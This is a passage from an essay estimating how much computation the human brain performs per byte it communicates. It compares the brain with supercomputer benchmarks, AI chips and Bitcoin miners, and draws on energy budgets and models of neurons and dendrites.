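- eos-dfw in June 2025, on half as many chips: 1,300
- Nvidia's own EOS cluster: 3,400
- MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona: 12,000

The networks and the sizes of the test graphs also differed, so software does not account for the whole factor of 15. But NVIDIA attributes its record largely to a redesign that lets the graphics chips send small messages directly to one another, without involving the CPUs. At 10^14 TEPS, near the middle of the AI Impacts range for the brain, an estimate based on the same kind of chip can therefore be about 10^17 or about 10^18 FLOP/s, depending on the program, the network and the test graph.

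Fugaku is a cleaner example because its hardware stayed the same. An earlier Graph500 list puts it at 1.39×10^14 TEPS on 152,064 nodes (separate computers within the machine). By June 2025 it had reached 2.04×10^14 on the same number of nodes, with a graph twice the size. RIKEN's *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking* (2025) confirms the date. In June 2020 the score was only 0.71×10^14, according to Graph500 (2020).

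Frontier's high ratio may be partly an accident of this sort. The Graph500 list describes Frontier's program as a derivative of Fugaku's, but Fugaku has no graphics chips, while Frontier gets most of its arithmetic capacity from them. If the program makes poor use of those chips, much of the capacity counted in Frontier's FLOP/s contributed little to its TEPS score.

Scaling by cores is also less reliable than it seemed in 2015. It can't be used for Aurora, because Graph500 lists 51 million cores and the TOP500 lists 9 million, so the two organizations must be counting different things. The table therefore uses Aurora's full FLOP/s. The adjustment also assumes that a machine with twice the cores would follow links twice as fast, which is badly wrong at the extremes. Tianhe-2 scored 2.06×10^12 TEPS with 196,608 cores, while a single server at Hunan University scored 1.85×10^12 with 64.

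That server had a far easier problem, a graph of about 67 million points against Tianhe-2's 69 billion, and it didn't have to send messages across a network. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), which ranks machines by TEPS per watt, puts runs like this in a separate "small data" class. But a 64-core machine in the "big data" class still reached 1.06×10^12 TEPS on a graph of about a billion points.

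A server with 64 cores cannot read a trillion links every second, because its memory is too slow to deliver them. Programs get around this limit by skipping links. Once a search has reached most of the graph, the program stops following links outward and instead checks each remaining point's links until it finds a neighbour that the search has already reached. It skips the point's other links, but the benchmark still counts them, because it counts every link in the part of the graph the search covered.

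This weakens the comparison with brains. A spike does travel to every synapse on the axon, and AI Impacts counts every arrival. A modern Graph500 score also counts links that the program skipped, and better programs skip more. The Hunan server's processors can perform roughly 2×10^12 FLOP/s, about one FLOP/s per TEPS. At that ratio, the brain would perform somewhere between 2×10^13 and 7×10^14 FLOP/s. That estimate isn't credible, but the benchmark gives no principled reason to prefer the one based on Frontier.

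Fugaku is a good candidate for a single reference machine. Its test graph has about 1.4×10^14 links, close to the 1.8×10^14 synapses at the low end of AI Impacts's count, and its TEPS score falls inside the range for the brain, so no extrapolation in size is needed. Using Fugaku's ratio would raise the published estimate about fourfold.

The ratio also depends on the choice of FLOP/s score. Replacing the standard TOP500 score with the HPCG score, which depends more on how fast a machine moves data, gives about 80 FLOP per TEPS for both Fugaku and Aurora and 470 for Frontier. This reduces the spread among the three from a factor of 21 to a factor of six and puts the estimate for the brain between 10^15 and 3×10^17 FLOP/s. But HPCG measures how much arithmetic a machine does when data movement limits it, and the original question was how much arithmetic would be enough for a machine with all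 the bandwidth it needed.

### A miner and a switch

The V100's ratio fails completely for some machines. A Bitcoin miner tries numbers until a scrambling function called SHA-256 turns one into a result below a set target. Bitmain's Antminer S21 makes about 2×10^14 attempts per second. Each attempt takes a few thousand simple integer operations, for a total of around 10^18 per second. The miner needs only a few kilobytes of new job data every half minute or so, perhaps 100 bytes per second. From that bandwidth and the V100's off-chip ratio of 420 FLOP per byte, we would infer only about 40,000 FLOP/s.

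An ordinary computer would need something like 10^18 operations per second to match a miner at its task, so the estimate from the miner's bandwidth is too low by more than 13 orders of magnitude. This comparison uses the ordinary computer's speed because Carlsmith's definition concerns matching performance at a task. The miner itself performs no floating point operations.

For a network switch, the V100's ratio errs in the other direction, overestimating computing power. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 is designed to pass data along unchanged, receiving up to 1.3×10^13 bytes per second and sending out as many. The ratio would put its computing power at 10^16 FLOP/s, the bottom of the AI Impacts range for the brain.

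Both devices are counterexamples to any general law relating how much arithmetic a machine does to how much it communicates, though nobody proposes to model the brain on either.

### Should only brain-like machines count?

One could reasonably object that the miner, the switch and perhaps even Frontier are the wrong comparison. The brain recognises objects, understands speech and plans movements, so the relevant machines are those built for such work, which today are AI chips.

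The reply helps a good deal if we define the class narrowly. In 8-bit arithmetic, the H100 performs 590 FLOP per byte of memory bandwidth and Ironwood performs 630. These ratios are within 7% of each other, even though the chips come from competing companies and have quite different designs. Their off-chip ratios, 2,200 and 3,800, are within a factor of two. A defender of the method could fairly say that designers who face the same workload choose similar ratios.

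The workload varies even within one AI system. A language model first reads the user's text and then writes a reply, and the two phases need very different hardware. Suppose that each of the model's weights takes up one byte and that processing one word takes two FLOP per weight, a multiplication and an addition. When the model reads a text of 1,000 words, the chip can fetch each weight once and apply it to all of them, performing 2,000 FLOP per byte. When the model writes, it must finish each word before starting the next, so the chip has to fetch all the weights again for every word and performs only 2 FLOP per byte. Serving 100 users at once raises this to 200, which is still a tenth of the figure for reading.

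Chip designers have responded by building separate chips for each phase. Nvidia's Rubin CPX, announced in September 2025 for the reading phase, performs 3×10^16 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic and has about 2×10^12 bytes per second of memory bandwidth, or 15,000 FLOP per byte. Chips from the company Groq suit the writing phase. The first performs 7.5×10^14 8-bit operations per second and reads its on-chip memory at 8×10^13 bytes per second, or about 9 operations per byte. The two ratios differ by a factor of 1,600, although both chips are designed to run the same kind of model. Nvidia has since licensed Groq's designs for a writing chip of its own.

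The brain is more like the writing chip in that a person hears or reads words one after another and cannot process a whole page in parallel. Groq's chips and the WSE-3 also keep their weights close to the arithmetic, as the brain does. If resemblance to the brain is what matters, their ratios of 6 to 9 are better guides than the H100's 590.

But those low ratios include the reading of weights as traffic, and Christiano's 10^11 bytes per second for the brain leaves weights out. A consistent comparison would count a byte for every synaptic event. At one spike per second, 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses then give 1 to 3×10^15 FLOP/s, which is close to Carlsmith's central figure. This match isn't independent support, because the calculation has become the mechanistic method, with 6 to 9 FLOP for each synaptic event. The more closely a chip's placement of weights resembles the brain's, the less the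 estimate depends on communication between neurons.

The memory ratio still ranges from 6 to 15,000 across AI chips as a whole. Comparing only general-purpose AI processors of a single generation, at a single precision, narrows the range to a factor of two or less, but anyone who does this must explain why the brain belongs with that group and not with the wafer or the writing chip.

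## The argument from efficient spending

The comparisons with chips work only if the brain belongs with a particular group of machines. Christiano has a stronger argument that does not require choosing a group. Evolution, like chip designers, had limited energy and space to divide between computation and communication. A brain with a huge amount of computation and very little communication would therefore be badly designed, because giving up a little computation would allow much more communication.

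Carlsmith applies this to a brain that performs the equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s but has only the bandwidth Christiano estimated. That brain would perform 10^9 FLOP for each byte it moved over short distances. If moving a byte took as much energy as 100 FLOP, computation would use ten million times as much energy as communication, and halving the computation would free enough energy for about five million times as much communication. It would be odd if evolution had not shifted some energy from computation to communication.

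To get an estimate from this argument, we need a production function, a formula that gives a system's performance from its amounts of computation and communication. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano would start with something like logarithmic returns, in which each doubling of either resource adds the same amount to performance. He warns that computation and communication aren't really separate categories, and that an accurate model would be much messier.

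### Deriving the equal split

Let C be the FLOP/s and B the bytes per second. Let pC be the energy cost of one FLOP and pB the energy cost of moving one byte, so that pC·C and pB·B are both in watts. With a total budget of E watts, the designer's problem is to make

performance = log C + log B

as large as possible while keeping

pC·C + pB·B = E.

In the best design, moving a watt from one use to the other cannot help. An extra watt of computation buys 1/pC more FLOP/s, and each of these adds 1/C to log C, so the gain is 1/(pC·C). An extra watt of communication gains 1/(pB·B) in the same way. The two gains are equal when

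pC·C = pB·B, which means that C/B = pB/pC.

Each resource gets half the budget, whatever the prices are. The ratio of FLOP/s to bandwidth depends entirely on the prices.

A V100 performs 100 FLOP per byte of memory bandwidth, so the rule implies that moving a byte takes as much energy as 100 FLOP. Half of the chip's 300 watts would go to computation and half to memory bandwidth, or 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP and 150 per byte.

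The equal split between computation and communication carries over from chips to brains. A brain that followed the rule would spend 10 of its 20 watts on computation. If it used as much energy per FLOP as the V100, it would perform 7×10^12 FLOP/s, the same estimate as from comparing power alone. If it used a hundredth of that energy, it would perform 7×10^14. The V100's ratio of 100 FLOP per byte carries over only if the ratio of energy per byte to energy per FLOP is the same in the brain, which the argument so far doesn't establish. Estimating the brain's computing power this way therefore requires knowing how much energy it uses per FLOP, which is also unknown.

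Christiano thinks an equal split is reasonable for a wide range of production functions, not just the logarithmic one. He argues that spending half the budget on a resource will probably provide at least half of what it can offer, while halving that resource's share would increase the other resource's share by only 50%.

Under logarithmic returns, we can score a design by the square root of C × B, which ranks designs in the same order as the formula above and doubles when the whole budget doubles. Compared with an even split, a 2:1 split lowers the score by 6%, a 4:1 split by 20%, and a 35:1 split by about two thirds.

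If we allow a loss of up to 20%, the ratio of FLOP/s to bandwidth can be up to four times higher or lower than the ideal, a 16-fold range. But a 35:1 split would be a serious waste, because a brain with the ideal split could do the same work on a third of the energy. *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003) puts the brain's share of the body's resting energy use at 20% in adults and 60% in infants, so saving that much energy would have been a large advantage.

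### Fixed proportions

The roofline formula is also a production function. If a task needs k FLOP per byte, performance is the smaller of C and k × B, and a balanced design has C = k × B. Prices then affect the spending shares but not the ratio of C to B, the reverse of the logarithmic case.

Suppose a chip splits its energy evenly between computation and communication at 100 FLOP per byte, and that computation in the brain, relative to communication, takes 1/100 as much energy as it does on the chip.

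| | Chip | Brain, logarithmic returns | Brain, fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a byte, in FLOP | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of energy spent on computation | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| FLOP per byte | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| FLOP/s at 10^11 bytes/s | | 10^15 | 10^13 |

Under fixed proportions, the chip's ratio carries over to the brain, but only if both perform tasks with the same k. That assumption failed badly even among AI chips, because reading and writing text need very different hardware.

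Logarithmic returns also predict an even split of the brain's energy budget, while fixed proportions allow any split.

### What brains spend

Neuroscientists have made budgets of this kind by estimating how many molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, each process uses. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimates that one spike in the human cortex uses 2.4×10^9 ATP molecules. Postsynaptic currents, which flow into the receiving neurons when the spike arrives, account for 52% of this. Sending the spike along the axon takes 33%, and its spread through the neuron's own dendrites takes 6%. The remaining 9% goes to releasing and recycling transmitter, the chemical that crosses the synapse.

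*Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) revised an older budget after experiments showed that mammals' spikes use less energy than assumed. The older budget relied on the squid's giant axon, where a spike lets in four times the theoretical minimum of sodium. In mammals' cortical neurons, a spike lets in only 24% more than the minimum. The revision cut spikes' share of signalling energy in the cortex from 47% to 21% and raised the share of postsynaptic currents from 34% to 50%. Maintaining resting potentials, the voltages of silent neurons, takes another 20%, and releasing and recycling transmitter takes 9%.

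Neither budget is divided into computation and communication. Someone thinking of computers would naturally count postsynaptic currents as computation, because that is where a neuron weights and sums its inputs, and count spikes and transmitter as communication. Both budgets then split fairly evenly. Computation takes up 52% of Lennie's budget and communication 42%, while the shares in the cortical budget of Howarth and colleagues are 50% and 30%. If resting potentials also count as communication, the second budget splits exactly in half.

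The cerebellum shows how much the apparent support for the equal split depends on how resting potentials are counted. Postsynaptic currents take 22% of its signalling energy, and spikes and transmitter take 24%. Resting potentials take the other 54%, mainly because the cerebellum has vast numbers of tiny granule cells, each with a very long axon to maintain. If the energy for resting potentials counts as maintaining the wiring, communication takes 78%.

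Howarth and colleagues also divide the cerebellum's energy use by stage. Recoding the incoming signals takes 53%, passing the result to the output neurons takes 32%, and computing the output takes 15%. By this measure, most of the energy goes to processing, although every stage includes spikes and synapses.

Levy and Calvert's 2021 paper reaches a very different conclusion, that communication in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation, with about 3.5 watts for communication and 0.1 for computation. Levy and Calvert also count spikes and transmitter release as communication, and postsynaptic currents as computation.

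Lennie's estimate and Levy and Calvert's differ mostly in the energy they assign to communication. At 0.16 spikes per second, Lennie's figures imply about 0.36 watts for the cortex's postsynaptic currents, roughly four times Levy and Calvert's figure. They imply about the same amount again for all the other energy a spike uses, a tenth of Levy and Calvert's 3.5 watts for communication. Lennie leaves out the insulated axons that run beneath the cortex and counts resting potentials separately, at about 1.6 watts in neurons. Most of the gap probably comes from which axons and which ongoing energy uses each estimate counts as communication.

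The split can be much more uneven under other definitions. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), in *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, attribute 99.998% of the energy use to communication, a ratio of about 50,000 to 1. They count postsynaptic currents as communication too, because these currents carry the signal from the synapses to the initial segment, near the cell body, where the spike starts. They count only the adding up of the sodium channels that open there as computation.

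They defined computation so narrowly because, on the usual definition, a neuron uses more than 10^7 times Landauer's minimum energy for each bit it computes. This is awkward for the theory that evolution made neurons energy-efficient, and the narrow definition brings one part of the neuron's work close to the minimum. That may be a good way to think about thermodynamics, but it is a strange basis for comparing brains with chips, because nobody would count a chip's multiplications as communication.

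Other work suggests the opposite. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) finds that synapses use most of the cortex's energy, often close to 90%. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* explains that early energy budgets gave spikes too large a share, probably because they assumed that synapses release transmitter less often than they do. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* adds that those budgets may also have underestimated the energy needed to recycle transmitter. If all the energy used at synapses counted as computation, computation could use about nine times as much energy as communication.

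| Budget | Counted as computation | Counted as communication | Computation : communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains*, high values | All synaptic costs | Everything else | 9 : 1 |
| Howarth and colleagues, cortex, without resting potentials | Postsynaptic currents | Spikes and transmitter | 1.7 : 1 |
| Lennie, cost of one spike | Postsynaptic currents | Axon and transmitter | 1.2 : 1 |
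| Howarth and colleagues, cerebellum, without resting potentials | Postsynaptic currents | Spikes and transmitter | 1 : 1.1 |
| Levy and Calvert, cortex | Postsynaptic currents | Spikes, transmitter and other signalling costs | 1 : 35 |
| Levy and colleagues | Adding up at the initial segment | Everything before that | 1 : 50,000 |

The middle rows fit the equal split surprisingly well, and they use the most computer-like definition of computation. But someone who didn't already expect an equal split would have trouble finding one in this table.

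The brain has limited space as well as limited energy. Laughlin and Sejnowski report that axons and dendrites fill about 60% of the cortex's grey matter, while wiring takes up to 90% of the volume of a chip. They cite an analysis in which 60% is the fraction that minimizes local delays, because thicker axons carry signals faster but push neurons further apart. This is evidence of efficient design, but only for speed, and the 60% isn't purely communication because dendrites add up signals as well as carry them. A brain might also split its energy evenly between communication and computation but its space unevenly, in which case the derivation would need to account for the space each one takes as well as the energy.

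### What chips spend

Christiano's impression is that current supercomputers spend comparable amounts of energy on computation and on communication, including communication within chips. As with the brain, whether this is right depends on what counts as computation and what counts as communication.

*Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites a review in which adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 0.02 picojoules, and fetching them from memory takes about 1,300, or 64,000 times as much. The fetch takes about 160 picojoules per byte, close to the 150 that the equal split implied for the V100. But the addition takes only 1/75 of the 1.5 picojoules per FLOP that the split implied.

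At 0.02 picojoules each, the V100's 10^14 operations per second would use only 2 of its 300 watts. A multiplication takes more energy than an addition, and the V100's circuits are several generations old, but even ten times the energy per operation would come to only 20 watts. Memory traffic at 160 picojoules per byte would use 160 watts, which is probably too high, because the V100's memory sits right beside the processor and takes less energy to read. Much of the remaining power goes to moving numbers inside the chip, storing them briefly and scheduling the work. If these count as computation, the chip's power could be split roughly evenly between computation and communication. If they count as communication, computation uses between 1% and 7% of the chip's power, not far from Levy and Calvert's 3% for the cortex.

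Designers of newer chips have made the kind of trade the argument describes. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* lists a peak of 4×10^12 FLOP per joule for Nvidia's 2024 B200 chip in 16-bit arithmetic, but assumes 10^12 for real AI workloads, partly because they have to move data. Rubin, the B200's successor, does not perform more FLOP per joule at its peak. Its advantage comes largely from faster connections and from memory bandwidth, which rose from about 8×10^12 to 22×10^12 bytes per second.

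Still, engineers care about more than performance per watt. Christiano notes that traditional CPUs did less computation per unit of communication than today's AI chips, partly because software is easier to write when a program can use anything in memory. A CPU's ratio of computation to communication therefore partly reflects programmers' convenience, which evolution did not have to consider.

### What a lopsided split would mean

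Even if Levy and Calvert are right that the cortex uses 35 times as much energy for communication as for computation, the brain could still do a lot of computing if each operation takes little energy.

Lennie's figures let us estimate how much energy the brain uses to communicate and compute, assuming that an ATP molecule supplies about 10^-19 joules. A spike uses about 120 picojoules, excluding the postsynaptic currents. At 10 bits per spike, this is about 95 picojoules per byte, not far from the 160 picojoules per byte for a fetch from a chip's memory, although the spike delivers its message to thousands of places. The postsynaptic currents from one spike use 1.2×10^9 ATP molecules across 17,500 synapses, or about 0.007 picojoules per synaptic event. That is a third of the energy of a 32-bit addition and about 200 times less than the 1.5 picojoules per FLOP implied for the V100.

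If each synaptic event counts as one FLOP, then computation in the brain takes little energy, and logarithmic returns give a ratio of about 14,000 FLOP per byte. At 10^11 bytes per second, that is 1.4×10^15 FLOP/s. But the result depends on how many FLOP a synaptic event counts as. The mechanistic method starts with that question, and the communication method was supposed to avoid it.

A lopsided budget may also mean that the returns differ from Christiano's. If performance is a·log C + b·log B, the best split is a to b instead of half and half. A 1:35 split would then mean that a given percentage increase in communication improves the brain's performance 35 times as much as the same percentage increase in computation. To use the formula, we would need to know the weights a and b, which nobody has measured for a brain.

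Or the two resources may be poor substitutes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 for fixed proportions and 1 for logarithmic returns. If communication becomes r times more expensive relative to computation, the best ratio of FLOP/s to bandwidth rises by a factor of r^σ, and spending on computation relative to communication changes by a factor of r^(σ − 1). Suppose we start again from a chip with an even split and 100 FLOP per byte. Spending on computation and communication reaches a 1:35 split when r = 35^(1/(1 − σ)), and the best ratio of FLOP/s to bandwidth is then 35^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the chip's.

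| Elasticity σ | FLOP per byte in the brain | FLOP/s at 10^11 bytes/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 100 | 10^13 |
| 0.5 | 3,500 | 3.5×10^14 |
| 0.75 | 4.3 million | 4×10^17 |

The same energy budget is therefore consistent with computing power anywhere from the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range to above its top. Measuring the split more precisely would not help much without some idea of σ.

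Even with this freedom, the argument counts against the largest estimates. On an even split, a brain that performed 10^20 FLOP/s on 10 watts would use 10^-19 joules per FLOP, the energy from one ATP molecule. Christiano is very willing to bet that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules for the equivalent of a FLOP, which would limit it to 10^19 FLOP/s. That limit depends far more on his judgment about ATP than on the production function, and it is 10,000 times Carlsmith's central figure.

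### Evolution is not an engineer

Carlsmith lists the different constraints on evolution and human designers among the main objections to the method. For example, thin axons conduct slowly, so a brain has to use more space to send signals faster. Doubling a neuron's signal-to-noise ratio takes four times as many ion channels and therefore about four times the energy. A brain also has to grow, wire itself, and repair itself while in use. Howarth and colleagues cite estimates that "housekeeping", such as replacing molecules and transporting material along axons, takes 25% to 50% of the brain's energy.

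A defender can reply that most of these constraints only change how many resources a unit of communication or computation takes. If axons are slow and bulky, communication takes more resources in brains than in chips, and a good design accounts for that. The logarithmic rule holds however large these requirements are, so the equal split survives. Some evidence also suggests that evolution economizes on wiring. The neurons of the worm *C. elegans* form 11 clusters, and Laughlin and Sejnowski report that an exhaustive search of alternative arrangements found none that needed less wire.

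This reply defends only the claim about the shares of resources that go to computing and communication. The FLOP per byte would still differ between brains and chips. Slow axons make communication harder in the brain, which favors a higher ratio, but the brain can run its wires in three dimensions, while a chip has only a few flat layers of wiring, which favors a lower one. The evidence from the worm is also limited. The search took the connections as given and varied only where the clusters went, so it doesn't show that the worm has the right number of connections for the amount of computing it does.

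Other constraints change what computation is good for, and these are harder to treat as prices. A commenter on *brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines an image-processing algorithm that needs far fewer operations in total but must perform 1,000 sequential steps per image. The commenter argues that evolution would not have found it because brains are too slow. Laughlin and Sejnowski suggest that noise, which builds up from stage to stage, may also limit how many steps a brain can compute in a row. If so, extra computation is worth less to a brain than to a chip, and the two have different production functions even when they do the same task.

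### Matching the brain with less computation

Christiano's production function has a second use that doesn't require knowing how much the brain computes. Even if biology can do huge amounts of computation with few resources, a machine with much more bandwidth than the brain might match its performance with fewer FLOP/s, because extra computation adds less when communication is scarce.

If returns are logarithmic, two systems with the same product of FLOP/s and bandwidth perform equally well. A machine with 10^15 FLOP/s and 10^13 bytes per second would match a brain with 10^17 FLOP/s and 10^11 bytes per second, since both products are 10^28. A V100, with 10^14 FLOP/s and 10^12 bytes per second, would match a brain with Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s and the same 10^11 bytes per second.

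This result is attractive to anyone who wants to know whether current hardware is good enough, but it is easy to overextend. By the same rule, a single Rubin chip, with a 4-bit speed of 3.5×10^16 FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 2.2×10^13 bytes per second, would match a brain with 8×10^18 FLOP/s. That seems too high, because the formula leaves out memory capacity, and the chip has far less of it than a brain.

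The trade also depends on the resources being good substitutes. Programs can sometimes exchange one for the other. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a very large simulation of the brain, lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of its synapses. His program used extra computation instead, regenerating the simulated anatomy at every time step. A program can also save computation by looking up stored results. The extreme case is a giant table with an answer for every possible input, which Carlsmith's definition of a sufficient FLOP/s budget excludes by ruling out unrealistic amounts of other resources.

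Under fixed proportions, whether the trade works depends on k, the FLOP the task needs per byte. The table gives the performance of the same two systems, measured in usable FLOP/s.

| FLOP the task needs per byte | Brain: 10^17 FLOP/s, 10^11 bytes/s | Machine: 10^15 FLOP/s, 10^13 bytes/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| 10,000 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^17 | 10^15 |

In the first row, communication limits the brain and most of its computing power is idle, so the machine does 100 times better. In the last row, the brain uses all of its computing power. The machine reaches only 1% of the brain's performance there, and more bandwidth would not help it.

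When tasks need computation and communication in fixed proportions, a brain with 10^17 FLOP/s and 10^11 bytes per second is efficient only if its tasks need a million FLOP per byte. If they needed fewer, some of its computation would go unused. A machine could therefore do the same tasks with less computation only if evolution wasted some of the brain's, and the argument from efficient spending assumes that it didn't.

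## How much the brain may compute for each bit it sends

The communication method works only if the brain does about as much computation per byte of traffic as the machine it is compared with. The main objection is that the brain may do far more or far less.

Dividing Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s by Christiano's 10^11 bytes per second of short-distance traffic gives 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per byte, compared with about 100 for a V100. The bottom of that range is misleading because Carlsmith's 10^13 is based on 0.1 spikes per second and Christiano's 10^11 on one. Calculating the ratio for a single spike avoids this mismatch. A spike carries about 1.25 bytes and reaches 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. If each arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model, the ratio is 800 to 800,000 FLOP per byte at any firing rate, or 8 to 8,000 times the V100's.

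This comparison can't refute the communication method by itself, because its FLOP count comes from the mechanistic method. A reader who doubts that count can take the mismatch as a sign that it is too high, and one who trusts it doesn't need a second estimate. The objection is only interesting if there is a reason to expect a different ratio in brains that doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

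### Weights that stay where they are

The clearest reason is that synapses store their own weights. Adam Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, adds in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* that a conventional computer may need many extra operations to locate, address and update values in a separate memory.

Suppose, for example, that one layer of an artificial neural network has 10,000 input units and 10,000 output units, with a weight for every pair, or 10^8 weights in all. To process one set of inputs, a machine multiplies each input by 10,000 weights and adds up the products for each output. That takes 10^8 multiplications and about as many additions, or about 2×10^8 FLOP. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 2×10^8 bytes, too much to fit in the memory next to a V100's arithmetic units.

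The V100 therefore reads the weights from its main memory. It moves 2×10^8 bytes of weights, 20,000 bytes of inputs and 20,000 bytes of outputs, and performs one FLOP per byte moved. At that ratio, 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

Batching, which lets the chip reuse each weight it reads, raises the ratio.

| Sets of inputs processed together | FLOP | Bytes moved | FLOP per byte |
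|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2×10^8 | 2×10^8 | 1 |
| 100 | 2×10^10 | 2.04×10^8 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 2×10^11 | 2.4×10^8 | 830 |
| 10,000 | 2×10^12 | 6×10^8 | 3,300 |
| Any number, with the weights already in place | 2×10^8 per set | 40,000 per set | 5,000 |

When the V100 processes about 100 sets of inputs at a time, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic both take 0.2 milliseconds, and the whole chip is busy. Its 100 FLOP per byte therefore suits a machine that fetches its weights and reuses them across about a hundred sets of inputs, whereas a machine that keeps its weights in place gets 5,000 FLOP per byte from a single set.

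The brain is this kind of machine, but it sends spikes instead of 16-bit numbers. If each of the 10,000 input units is a neuron with 10,000 synapses, one spike delivers 1.25 bytes and triggers 10,000 additions, or 8,000 FLOP per byte. No multiplication is needed, because a spike either arrives or doesn't.

Anatomy gives a good reason to expect the brain to compute more than the V100 for each bit it sends. But the correction is just the fan-out, and applying it to Christiano's traffic gives 8×10^14 FLOP/s, which is again the count of synaptic events.

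The argument also doesn't specify which operations to count. A V100 running this layer multiplies every number by every weight, including the zeros. Half to nearly all of the numbers in deep learning can be zero, according to a white paper by the chip company Cerebras that Carlsmith cites. If a program updated every synapse in the brain once per millisecond at one FLOP each, whether or not a spike had arrived, it would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1 to 10 million FLOP per byte. If each synapse received one spike per second, 99.9% of those operations would add zero.

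One FLOP per arrival may instead be too few. Marblestone's best guess is 10 to 100. He imagines that a synapse might adjust its effect according to its recent spikes, the concentrations of various ions and the presence of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of cells behave. It would then resemble a small machine with dozens of internal states. He thinks thousands of FLOP per arrival would be very strange, because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and each is noisy.

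### Computation inside one neuron

The estimate so far assumes that the receiving neuron only adds its inputs. If its dendrites do more complex processing, the brain does more computation for the same amount of communication. Carlsmith cites recordings from live animals in which dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body, so most dendritic spikes cannot have triggered a spike in the axon.

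The best-known evidence for elaborate computation in dendrites comes from a 2021 paper by Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, reprinted in Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). They used a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron, from layer 5 of the cortex. They fed random spikes into its 1,278 synaptic inputs and trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell fired.

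Ordinary fully connected networks did badly, but a network with seven layers of 128 units, each taking input from a stretch of recent time, accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it ranked the two correctly 99% of the time.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, synaptic channels that pass more current when the membrane around them is already active, so that neighbouring inputs reinforce one another. *Functional Connectome* (2022) reports that a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough once the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation.

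Carlsmith calculates how many operations the seven-layer network needs. For each millisecond, the first layer takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiplications, where 35 is the number of time steps each unit looks back over. The other six layers take 3.4 million. Rounding the total up to 10 million and counting one addition per multiplication gives 2×10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2×10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. Dividing by 10^11 bytes per second of communication gives 2×10^10 FLOP per byte, which is 200 million times the V100's ratio.

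The brain can't be doing this arithmetic in any ordinary way. The figure is 200 times the ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s that follows from Christiano's bet about ATP. It also exceeds 9×10^20 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith calculates as the most that Landauer's principle would allow a 20-watt computer that does 8-bit arithmetic and discards its inputs. Beniaguev and his colleagues measured how much arithmetic one kind of network needs to imitate the cell. Carlsmith compares this to predicting a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer even though the hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does.

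The figure also depends on how well the researchers searched for smaller networks. They described their network's size as an upper bound, and Marblestone wanted to know how exhaustive the search had been. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), by Aaron Spieler and colleagues, matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 trainable parameters, about a thousandth as many as the earlier network, by building slowly fading memories into the model. If each parameter takes two FLOP per millisecond, a brain of such cells would need roughly 2×10^18 FLOP/s, still 20 times the top of the mechanistic range.

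Simpler models have also predicted simulated neurons' responses well. Carlsmith lists a 2003 study by Poirazi and colleagues in which a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in a simulated pyramidal neuron's responses, against 82% for a single layer. In a 2018 study by Ujfalussy and colleagues, a model that added up its inputs and applied one nonlinear step predicted more than 90% of a simulated cell's voltage. These studies used different cells and standards of accuracy, so they don't contradict Beniaguev's result, but they make it harder to assume that modeling a neuron generally takes seven layers.

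Another argument, from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, is based on the structure of dendrites. They form a tree, and much of what they do seems to amount to adding up the inputs on a branch and applying a nonlinear step to the sum. A tree cannot have more such steps than it has inputs. Suppose a nonlinear step takes 10 FLOP. A neuron that adds 1,000 inputs and applies one step takes 1,010 FLOP. If it instead applies a step on each of ten branches, then adds the results and applies a final step, it takes 1,120. Even a step for every input would raise the total only about elevenfold.

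Including the nonlinear steps changes the estimate little only if they happen about as often as the additions. If each input fires once per second, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives about one spike per millisecond, so the additions take about one FLOP per millisecond. If a model must also update a hundred dendritic branches every millisecond, the compute needed for the neuron rises at least a hundredfold.

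The main question is whether neurons use their complexity for anything. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing this by teaching a real cortical neuron to classify handwritten digits, a task that a network of the same size can learn. Christiano is very sceptical that one neuron could learn it. The thesis includes only a first attempt to place synapses on a simulated neuron so that it computes "exclusive or", firing when exactly one of two inputs is active. A simple unit that adds its inputs and applies a threshold cannot do this, so success would show that the neuron can do more than such a unit, though the task is much simpler than classifying digits.

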